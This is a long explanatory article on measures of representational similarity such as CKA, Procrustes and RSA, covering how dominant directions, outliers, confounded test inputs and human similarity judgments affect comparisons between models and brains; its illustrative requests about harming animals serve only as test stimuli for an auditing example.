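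Language models have a similar problem with particular tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a few "rogue" coordinates that are especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the input. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early language models, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), single activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values, one or two principal components can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers.

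Extreme points can also raise the score. Suppose the same input lies 100 times the typical distance from the mean in two otherwise unrelated models, again with 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 16. Their CKA is 0.94. Shuffling the rows doesn't expose the problem. Almost every shuffle pairs each extreme point with an ordinary one, so the shuffled scores are low and the real score is highly significant.

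### Deleting most of the directions

CKA can also stay high while a representation loses information that matters. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. At each step they measured how similar the reduced vectors were to the originals, and trained a linear classifier on the reduced vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a loss as detectable once this similarity fell below the similarity between the vectors of two BERT models trained from different seeds.

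| Measure | Share of components deleted before the loss is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA changed detectably. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on an image classifier, where CKA's threshold averaged 99%.

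Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that contribute most to a layer's activity, has the best results in the table but a different weakness. It scored the seventh layer of one BERT model as more similar to every other layer of that model than to the seventh layer of another BERT model trained from a different seed. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested whether representations that a measure scored as further apart differed more in classifier accuracy. When the representations varied in how many components were missing, the rank correlations were 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they varied by layer, the correlations were 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. Procrustes was near the top both times, which makes it a sensible default. None of the measures predicted well which models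 would fail on two sets of unusual language problems, where every correlation was below 0.25.

Variance can be a much worse guide to usefulness than it is in BERT. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small, and that removing them has almost no effect on the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29 to 269. The variances Quemy reports imply that a copy of the layer's representations with the top two directions intact and noise in the other 766 would be useless for predicting text but would still have a CKA of about 0.99 with the original.

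Other models have very different spectra. The effective dimension of the final layer was 1.4 in GPT-2 small, 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 113 in the much smaller Pythia-70m. The middle layers of the three Qwen models had effective dimensions between 1.02 and 1.09. Two of these middle layers could therefore have a CKA of 0.9 because they match along a single direction, while two Pythia layers would have to match along many to get the same score.

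### Scores raised by optimisation

Cloos and colleagues tested more directly what a high score guarantees. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked whether a linear classifier could identify the task from the adjusted numbers. In two of the five sets of recordings, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion, and the classifier had to identify which one they were attending to.

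Cloos and colleagues called a score "good" once the classifier was 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings. For one of the two dot experiments, the lowest good score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. On their angular version of the Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 for one dot experiment and 0.8 for the other, equivalent to Procrustes similarities of 0.71 and 0.95.

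In the second dot experiment, the synthetic data could reach a CKA close to 1 without ever matching the recordings on the task. Regression with no penalty or held-out data had the same problem. The optimisation captured the largest principal component first, and it captured the smaller ones much later with CKA than with Procrustes. A high Procrustes score also guaranteed a high CKA, at least on the recordings used for this test, but the reverse wasn't true.

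A real network trained on the task would have to encode what the monkeys were attending to, so ordinary comparisons are probably less misleading than those in this experiment. But the results still rule out using any fixed cut-off, such as 0.8, to call two systems similar.

It also suggests that CKA is a poor training target. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) tried to make representations of different people's brain activity more alike by rewarding high CKA. CKA rose within the training batches, but average RSA on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the reward's weight went from 0 to 30. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with each other achieved it but still behaved very similarly.

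### Simple features take up more variance

Giving the largest directions the most weight would be reasonable if variance reflected how much a network relied on each feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this with networks that had to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output, so both were equally important to the task.

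Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The example at the start of this section uses the same proportions, and there CKA hardly changes when noise replaces the smaller feature. The network still reported the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the top two principal components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

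Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other part of the gap comes from the number of ways a network can compute a feature. To compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can combine "either is on" with "not both are on", or "only the first is on" with "only the second is on". These methods produce different hidden vectors, and a network may spread its variance over several such intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance related to its inputs, the gap disappeared.

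A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it takes up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned all of them. In Transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more variance in the layer before the output.

These biases can reverse the result of a comparison. Under RSA, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The results were much the same with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance.

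This is a serious problem for the auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises requests that would harm animals. Whether a request mentions an animal is probably a simpler feature than whether it would harm one, so mentioning an animal could dominate the distances even if the model uses both features.

The bias doesn't always favour the simpler feature, so no standard correction is available. In one experiment with images of single objects, ResNets learned colour first but gave more variance to shape. Simple networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature.

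### Recompute without the top directions and points

The first diagnostic is the spectrum, the share of variance along each principal component. It is quick to compute and shows how many directions could be responsible for the score. In the example with shares of 50%, 5% and 1%, the effective dimension is only 3.9.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, provides a good example of why this matters. Parra trained small language models on different kinds of text and compared their vectors for English sentences. Models trained on machine code from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.86 with each other, close to the 0.90 for models trained on children's stories. But the machine-code models used only about three effective dimensions, while the story models used up to 26. On the same sentences, RSA with brain recordings peaked at 0.14 for the story models, and the machine-code models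 did no better than untrained ones. (On two other sets of recordings, the machine-code models had the highest RSA.)

The next step is to remove the largest component from both representations and recompute the score, then repeat with the largest two, five and ten. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA, which is simpler and works if the variance is concentrated in individual coordinates. If the score hardly changes, the agreement extends beyond the removed components. If it falls sharply, the claim should be limited to the removed directions. If it rises, those directions were obscuring agreement elsewhere. Parra's story models kept their lead in RSA after this step.

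Removing components also changes the chance level, so the shuffles have to be repeated. In the example, removing the 50% feature raises the effective dimension from 3.9 to 36. With 1,024 inputs, this raises the average CKA between two such models under shuffling from 0.004 to 0.035.

If removing the top component causes a large drop in the score, that component may be an artefact or the concept of interest, and much of the structure may remain without it. In synthetic data, *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that removing the top component lowered CKA with the original from 1 to 0.27, but agreement between two halves of the representation's coordinates fell only from 0.981 to 0.955.

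Computing each input's squared distance from the mean as a share of the total identifies extreme points. Among 10,000 inputs the average share is 0.01%, but a point at 50 times the typical distance has a share of 20%. Recomputing the score without the most extreme 1% of inputs in either model shows how much they affect it, and it's worth looking at what those inputs are. With language models, it's also worth repeating the comparison without first tokens and punctuation.

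A comparison of several measures can then show which kind of problem is present:

| Situation | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Mutual neighbours, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models share only a yes-or-no feature with 50% of the variance | 0.97 | about 0.5 | near chance |
| One of 10,000 points moves 100 times the typical distance | 0.24 | 0.71 | almost 1 |

Spearman RSA resists a single extreme point because ranking limits how much that point's distances can affect the score. It doesn't solve the problem of dominant directions, which influence the distances between all the points.

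Rescaling every direction to the same variance creates another problem, because it turns linear CKA into a form of CCA, which gives inflated scores for wide layers. If the claim is about a particular feature, it is better to train a linear classifier for that feature on each model's vectors and test it on new inputs. A feature with only 5% of the variance can be perfectly readable, as the hard feature was in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

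## Choose inputs that separate the intended feature from its companions

If harmful requests usually contain alarming words, a linear classifier for harmful intent can do well on new requests by detecting only those words. Similarity scores have the same weakness, because when two features occur together in the test inputs, a system that tracks one produces much the same distances as a system that tracks the other.

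### Intent and wording

The auditor from the first section wants to know whether a model recognises requests that would harm animals. Requests can vary in intent (harmful or benign) and in wording (alarming or plain):

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I poison a dog? | How much chocolate should I leave out for next door's dog? |
| Benign | How do I shoot a galloping horse without blur? | How much should I feed a puppy? |

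(Chocolate is toxic to dogs, and the horse question is about photography.)

Suppose one system separates requests only by intent and another only by wording. Let $a_i$ be 1 if request i is harmful and −1 if it is benign, and let $b_i$ be 1 if its wording is alarming and −1 if it is plain. Each system puts two requests at distance 0 if they share its feature and 1 if they don't:

$$d^A_{ij} = \frac{1 - a_i a_j}{2}, \qquad d^B_{ij} = \frac{1 - b_i b_j}{2}$$

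The RSA score is therefore the correlation between the products $a_i a_j$ and $b_i b_j$. If each value is equally common, both products average zero over many pairs and have a variance of 1, so their correlation is just the average of the two multiplied together. Since the two requests in a pair are independent draws, this average splits in two:

$$\text{RSA} = \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j b_i b_j] = \mathbb{E}[a_i b_i]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j b_j] = \rho^2$$

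where ρ is the correlation between intent and wording. If the features agree in 90% of requests, ρ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the RSA score is 0.64, although neither system responds to the other's feature. If a quarter of the requests fall in each cell of the table, ρ is 0 and so is the score. (For exactly n evenly crossed requests it is −1/(n − 2), which is −0.01 for 100 requests but −0.5 for the four in the table.)

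Using a different score doesn't help, since on the 90% set linear CKA is also 0.64 and Procrustes similarity is 0.8. Shuffling the rows doesn't help either, because the two sets of distances really are related.

Thornton's *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small* reports nearly the same squared relationship in simulations of normally distributed features. Thornton was worried about the opposite error, that RSA scores understate agreement. For example, a score of 0.49 between human and monkey brain recordings might reflect underlying features that correlate at 0.70. Because of this squaring, only a strong confound can produce a high score by itself, since two features that correlate at 0.5 give a score of only 0.25.

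### Mimic and modulation effects

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, deliberately built systems that use different features and measured how similar they appeared under RSA. Their simplest study represented made-up animals and vehicles as points in a two-dimensional plane. One system's similarities depended on the straight-line distance between two points, and the other's only on the angle between them, seen from the origin.

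In a set of birds and bicycles, the two clusters are centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and have a cosine of 0.25, so the system that uses straight-line distance and the one that uses cosine both separate the clusters, and the RSA score is high. In a set of dogs and airplanes, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are also 9.9 apart, but their cosine is 1, so only the system that uses straight-line distance separates them, and the score is low. Dujmović and colleagues use "mimic effect" for a high score between systems that work differently and "modulation effect" for a change in the score when the test set changes.

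They then looked for both effects in image classifiers. A normal network learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Other networks of the same design learned from copies of the photographs in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the class. These shortcut networks classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was absent. The normal network did equally well with or without it.

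For some shortcut networks, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them closely matched the normal network's distances between classes (a rank correlation above 0.90). On images with the pixel, these networks' RSA scores with the normal network were about as high as the scores between two normal networks. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the class distances, or ran opposite to them, the scores were much lower. On images without the pixel, all the shortcut networks scored low. The low scores for the other placements are also evidence against the objection that the networks learned the same features and differed only in their output layers.

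Two further studies used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. The macaque study used 3,200 images in eight categories, and the shortcut was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with positions chosen to match the distances in the monkeys' recordings. The human study used 92 test images in six categories. Here the researchers placed the pixel according to the category tree instead of the recordings, with animate categories closer to each other than to inanimate ones, and faces closer to each other than to bodies.

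Both times, the shortcut networks matched the brain data about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference for macaques (p = 0.38) or humans (p = 0.65). Unrelated or random positions gave significantly lower scores.

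The macaque result is less surprising than it sounds, because eight categories have only 28 distances between them and the researchers had tuned the patch positions to fit those distances. The human result is more worrying, because many real features probably follow the same tree. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in colour, texture and shape, so a network that used any one of these could match a brain that used another.

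Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences of this kind are "not just possible but also probable". Their studies show that the error is easy to make but, as they acknowledge, don't show that it affected any published comparison. The monkeys and people in these studies had seen the original photographs, so their brains never responded to the shortcut.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a confound in a dataset used by Brain-Score, a popular benchmark. Brain-Score ranks networks by how well a linear regression on their vectors predicts neural activity, and the result is taken as a measure of object recognition. In the dataset, each object appears on several random backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers gave four networks the same object from the same viewpoint that a monkey had seen, but on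 a different background. Across 168 pairs of images, the variance explained fell by more than half. The neurons may respond to backgrounds, so the original predictions weren't necessarily spurious, but much of the score didn't reflect object recognition.

### Replies from users of RSA

One reply is that RSA leaves out detail on purpose. Kriegeskorte, who helped develop the method, and Diedrichsen argue that whatever reads a brain region's output may depend on the distances between activity patterns, not on which neurons carry them. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full table of distances captures the information available to any linear decoder. Dujmović and colleagues agree that ignoring the identity of the neurons is useful, but object that RSA also ignores which property of the stimulus produced the distances. In the example of intent and wording,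 each system has a good linear readout, but for a different feature.

A more philosophical reply is that a concept's meaning consists of its relations to other concepts, so two systems with the same distances have the same representation by definition. Fodor and Lepore criticized this view in the 1990s. Suppose one person thinks of dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another thinks of them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs can occupy the same position in both spaces even though the two people think of them differently. The modulation effect is a problem even if we accept the relational view, because two systems can have matching relations on one test set but not on another.

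Random sampling doesn't remove a confound that exists in the whole population, even though it is sound to treat the test inputs as a random sample and generalise only to the population they came from. If 90% of all requests pair harmful intent with alarming words or benign intent with plain ones, a million randomly chosen requests will give the same 0.64 as a thousand.

Dujmović and colleagues don't want people to abandon RSA. They recommend it for comparing a system with distances that a specific hypothesis predicts, such as distances based only on brightness. When both sides of the comparison are complex systems, they advise researchers to:

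- test on more varied datasets,
- run controlled experiments that change one feature at a time,
- combine RSA with other methods, and
- report that the distances are similar, not that the systems are.

The controlled experiments matter most. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a later workshop paper, calls it necessary to manipulate images to remove the confounds. Adding other similarity scores is less useful here, since CKA and Procrustes give misleading scores on the same inputs.

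### Regress out similarity in the inputs

If a confound is measurable, one can try to subtract its effect. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this for similarity that is already present in the raw inputs. Let K be a model's table of similarities (or distances, for RSA) and $K_0$ the same kind of table computed from the inputs themselves, such as the pixels. They replace K with what remains after a regression on $K_0$:

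$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

They do this for both models and then compute CKA or RSA from the remainders. For CKA they also have to remove any negative eigenvalues from each remainder, because it may no longer be a valid table of inner products.

In one paper's opening example, two image classifiers with heavily randomised weights had a first-layer CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, which is the expected order. The example used only 20 images, so chance probably inflated the original scores as well.

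The correction made a large difference when the models came from different domains. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and checked whether each fine-tuned model's similarity to the original followed that language's similarity to English. The correction raised the rank correlation from −0.23 to 0.72, but only from 0.68 to 0.75 for four styles of image. It made little difference when they used CKA between image classifiers to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted photographs (0.139 against 0.145).

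The method can remove only what $K_0$ measures. If the auditor computes $K_0$ from the length of each request, and length is unrelated to both intent and wording, the regression subtracts nothing and the two systems still score 0.64. A count of alarming words would work better. But if the distances computed from that count correlate at 0.5 with the wording distances, and are related to intent only through wording, standard partial correlation lowers the score only to 0.59.

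The regression can also remove the evidence the researcher is looking for, if $K_0$ reflects the intended feature. Cui and colleagues mention that in some neuroscience applications the similarity of the inputs is itself of interest and should stay. They also assume that the inputs' effect is linear and additive, which may be why the correction works better in early layers than in deep ones. When they tried to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones, neither the original nor the corrected scores identified any trained pair in the last four of the network's eight blocks.

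### How far do scores carry over to other datasets?

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured the modulation effect in ordinary use by comparing 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They computed linear CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the differences in similarity between model pairs on one dataset carried over exactly to the other.

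The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Two models that are unusually alike on one dataset are therefore likely to be fairly alike on another, but a correlation of that size leaves over 40% of the variation between model pairs unexplained. Similarity scores from aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images agreed least with those from the other datasets.

The models' training objective mattered more than their size or architecture. Similarity scores carried over best from one dataset to another when both models were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels or captions. Scores carried over worst when one model had learned from labelled classes and the other from captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions push a model towards particular categories, so its features fit images outside those categories less well.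 They also suggest that the vectors they took from self-supervised models may come from a layer further from the model's training task. Training data is another possible cause, since only the models that learned from captions were trained on the very largest datasets.

In the later dispute about converging representations, the strength of the trend also depended on which captions the researchers used.

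*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that the choice of inputs can make systems that do the same job look different. For example, suppose four units respond to compass directions, each most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, the vectors for those four directions are all at right angles, so the distances between them are equal. If all the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, a linear readout can still recover any direction perfectly, but the vectors for north and east now have a cosine of 0.5, while those for north and south are still at right angles.

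The same four test directions can also hide a difference between codes. Turning the units by 20 or 70 degrees gives identical tables for north, east, south and west, but not for all the directions in between. Testing many directions avoids that mistake, but equivalent codes can still produce different distances.

### Build a crossed set

A crossed set contains every combination of the intended feature and its companions in equal numbers. For the auditor, the work could go as follows:

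1. List the features that usually accompany harmful intent, such as alarming words, length, topic and the source of the request.
2. Write requests in matched groups of four, like the table above, changing as little as possible between them. Five two-valued features have 32 combinations. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to keep up to seven such features uncorrelated, provided the model doesn't respond to particular combinations of features.
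3. Ask people who don't know the design to label each request, and compute the correlation between every pair of features from their labels. Small imbalances do little harm, since a correlation of 0.2 adds only about 0.04 to the score.
4. Simulate a system that uses each feature and check that the planned analysis identifies the right one. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), a test of this kind on simulated similarity judgments picked the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments.
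5. Compare the model's distances with the distances each feature predicts, and report all the results.
6. Repeat the comparison on a second crossed set by different writers.

To see what step 5 can reveal, suppose a model's vectors have a wording coordinate of ±3 and an intent coordinate of ±1, so that wording affects distances more than intent does. On the set where the features agree 90% of the time, the model's squared distances still have a correlation of 0.70 with the intent distances, which could be mistaken for good evidence that the model organises requests by intent. On the crossed set, that correlation is only 0.11, while the correlation with the wording distances is 0.99. The raw distances are even easier to interpret, because two requests that differ only in intent are 2 apart, compared with 6 for two that differ only in wording.

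### When the features can't be crossed

Some combinations of features are hard to find or impossible to write. A model can't group a request with harmful ones unless the text hints at a harmful purpose, so the harmful and harmless requests in a test must differ somewhere in their text.

Existing data can be balanced by keeping the exceptions, the requests whose wording doesn't match their intent, and adding an equal number of ordinary requests. If 100 requests include five harmful plain ones and five benign alarming ones, adding five harmful alarming ones and five benign plain ones gives a balanced set of 20, though the uncertainty will be large with so few requests. Testing only the exceptions would make the problem worse. Every harmful request would be plain and every benign one alarming, so the intent system and the wording system would produce identical distances and their RSA score would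 be 1.

If even this isn't possible, researchers should report how strongly the features correlate and what score a system would get using only the companion feature. If that score is 0.64, the model's 0.70 is weak evidence that it separates requests by intent. Researchers should also name any measure they used to regress out a confound, give the score for each dataset separately, and claim only that the model separates these requests by intent or by the wording that usually comes with it.

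## Compare the distances with human judgments

A crossed set of inputs can show which feature a model's distances follow, but only among the features the set's designers included. Researchers have to ask people how similar things are before claiming that a model's concepts match human ones, and the answers don't always follow the mathematical rules for distances.

### Is human similarity a distance?

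Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, collected evidence against treating similarity as a metric. When he asked 69 students whether they preferred to say that North Korea is similar to Red China or that Red China is similar to North Korea, 66 chose the first. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, and one group saw the two countries in each pair in the reverse order. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

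The asymmetry also appeared when people had to tell apart letters flashed on a screen. They mistakenly judged two letters to be the same 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained the other, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

Tversky proposed a formula based on features instead of distances. If A and B are the sets of features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

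$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A)$$

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term counts what the items share, the second what only a has, and the third what only b has. Suppose North Korea and China share two features, North Korea has one of its own and China has four, all equally prominent. People tend to focus on the first item in a comparison, so let α be 0.4 and β only 0.1, with θ = 1. North Korea's similarity to China is then 2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.2, but China's similarity to North Korea is 2 − 1.6 − 0.1 = 0.3.

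The formula also predicts that the asymmetry disappears when people are asked how similar two items are to each other, because neither item comes first and α therefore equals β. Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings. Researchers who want to compare human answers with a metric can therefore ask a non-directional question or average the answers over both orders.

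Tversky's case against the triangle inequality was weaker. In his example, Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity removes any such violation without changing the order of the pairs. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 3 break the rule, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy it. Tversky's example therefore bears on claims about the sizes of distances, but not on claims about their order.

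Context is harder to deal with because a fixed table of distances can't capture how people's similarity judgments change with the options they are given. In one of Tversky's experiments, people chose which of three countries was most like Austria. They most often chose Sweden when the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when Norway replaced Poland.

Nosofsky's reply, in 1986, was to keep the geometry but let the weights of the dimensions change with the context. A simple version of such a distance is

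$$d_w(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,|x_k - y_k|, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Jamaica, Cuba and Russia can be described by location and type of politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). If people put 90% of the weight on location when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, the distance is 0.1. If they put 90% on politics when they compare Cuba with Russia, that distance is also 0.1. Jamaica and Russia are 1 apart however the weight is split. These three distances break the triangle inequality because 1 is greater than 0.1 + 0.1, although the distances under any single set of weights obey it.

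This defense of the geometric account works only if something other than the answers determines the weights, because weights that can change freely with every comparison could fit almost any answers. The weights also don't explain asymmetry unless they depend on the direction of the comparison.

### Adding context to a model's distances

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, applied the same idea to image models. Their network takes a context image c and produces a matrix $A_c$, which sets how much each direction counts when comparing two other images:

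$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde x_i^\top A_c\, \tilde x_j$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the vector for image i after a learned linear map and scaling to length 1. The matrix has the same role as M in the Mahalanobis distance, but it changes with the context. In one example, the images were a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. With a deer as the context, the model picked the canoe, as people had.

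Across six image models, accuracy on more than 125,000 held-out trials was 46% to 60% with the learned map alone and 54% to 69% with context as well. Adding context raised each model's accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

The test's design guaranteed some of this gain. Participants had seen a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with one of the six rejected images, counted the rejected one as the odd one out and used the query as the context. A model without the query has no information about what the participant was trying to match. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected one, which the participants never had to judge. A good control would be a model that simply rejects the image least like the query.

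### The odd-one-out task

Most current comparisons with people use a simpler task, picking the odd one out of three things. The task has no direction of comparison and needs no rating scale, and the third item gives some context for comparing the other two. The largest collection of answers, THINGS, has about 4.7 million from 12,340 online participants, who judged photographs of 1,854 objects. These answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

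To get an answer from a model, researchers compute the similarity of each pair and pick the item left out of the most similar pair. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used dot products and generated 20 million answers from one network this way. To get probabilities as well, *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, a study by Avitan and Golan, uses

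$$P(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where S is the dot product and T is a temperature. If *dog* and *wolf* have a similarity of 2 and *truck* has a similarity of 0 to both, the model picks *truck* with probability 0.79 at T = 1 and 0.58 at T = 2. The temperature changes the confidence but not the most likely answer.

Accuracy on this task is evidence for a claim about order, and only for pairs that share an item. It also depends on the similarity measure in the formula. Dot products favour long vectors, so a network could do well with dot products and worse with cosines, or the reverse, and someone who plans to use cosines should therefore run the test with them.

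Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, but no model can reach 100% because people disagree. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy a model could achieve given that disagreement. To estimate it, Avitan and Golan used 1,000 sets of three, each judged by about 30 people. They compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the others. Averaged over all people and sets, the answers matched 67.8% of the time.

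Evenly split sets make this method's estimate of the ceiling slightly too low. If 30 people split 15 to 15, removing any one of them leaves the other answer ahead, so the set scores 0%, although the best possible predictor would match half of the answers. Another published estimate of the ceiling for THINGS is 66.67%. A raw score looks better when compared with either ceiling. For example, an accuracy of 53.7% is 59% of the way from guessing to the 67.8% ceiling.

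### How human-like are current models?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments on the 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a review of such comparisons by Ramidi and Scharp (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long out of date. Du and colleagues fitted 66-dimensional vectors to the judgments. The dimensions were easy to interpret, and the vectors matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models agreed with people's choices more consistently than the language models did.

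These vectors come from the models' answers, not from their hidden layers. They are good evidence that the models can judge similarity much as people do, but they provide little evidence about whether distances inside the models follow the same pattern. The vectors are easy to interpret partly due to the fitting method, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries because people find those easier to read.

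*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open-weight models. Each model answered 35,000 questions such as "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?", covering 128 of the THINGS objects. The researchers then fitted a 30-dimensional vector to each object from the model's answers and used a Procrustes comparison to measure how much of the variation in the human vectors the model's vectors explained.

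Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a match with human judgments. Models with more parameters matched them better (a correlation of 0.45), but size explained nothing extra once the regression included the other properties. Training on images did not predict the match by itself and predicted a slightly worse match after the same adjustment, though the sample contained few multimodal models. The main results also held for 213 emotion words.

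It isn't clear how much of instruction tuning's effect comes from changes to the model's concepts. A model that often misunderstands the question gives noisier answers, so its fitted vectors will match the human ones less well even if its concepts are the same. General ability also doesn't guarantee a high score, since several open models beat OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4. fastText, an older method that stores one fixed vector per word and answers no questions, scored notably high too, so matching people on 128 common objects may not require much more than knowing which words appear in similar texts.

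The match may be worse for other kinds of meaning. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that text-only models matched the ratings less closely on features tied to the senses and movement. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed fairly well with people's ratings of individual sentences, but less well on how the sentences related to each other. For sarcasm and Gen Z slang, its second study found RSA correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 between models and people, lower than the correlations between people.

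Researchers who use a model's hidden layers instead of its answers have to choose a layer, and the best choice varies. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, the final layer matched people best in every convolutional network, an older type of image model, while the middle layers matched best in Transformers trained on images with captions. If researchers pick the layer with the highest score, they need a separate set of human answers to measure how well it matches people.

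### Raw distances or a fitted map?

The biggest choice in these comparisons is whether to use a model's vectors as they are or to fit a linear map to human answers first. The two methods can give opposite results.

In the model from the previous section, each vector has a wording coordinate of ±3 and an intent coordinate of ±1. A request about poisoning a dog (alarming and harmful) has the vector (3, 1), one about how much chocolate to leave out for a neighbour's dog (plain and harmful) has (−3, 1), and one about how to "shoot" a running dog without blur (alarming and benign) has (3, −1). People who understand the requests would probably pick the photography question as the odd one out. By the model's dot products, the odd one out is the chocolate request, because the other two are the most similar pair, with a dot product of 8.

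A fitted map could multiply the intent coordinate by 10. The poisoning and chocolate requests would then have a dot product of 91, and the model's answer would match the human one. The fitted result shows that the model's vectors contain the distinction people care about, even though its raw distances mostly reflect something else.

Avitan and Golan measured the difference for 20 image models on THINGS. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of them, always on photographs that the fitting had not used:

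| Network | Raw vectors | Reweighted coordinates | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.3 |
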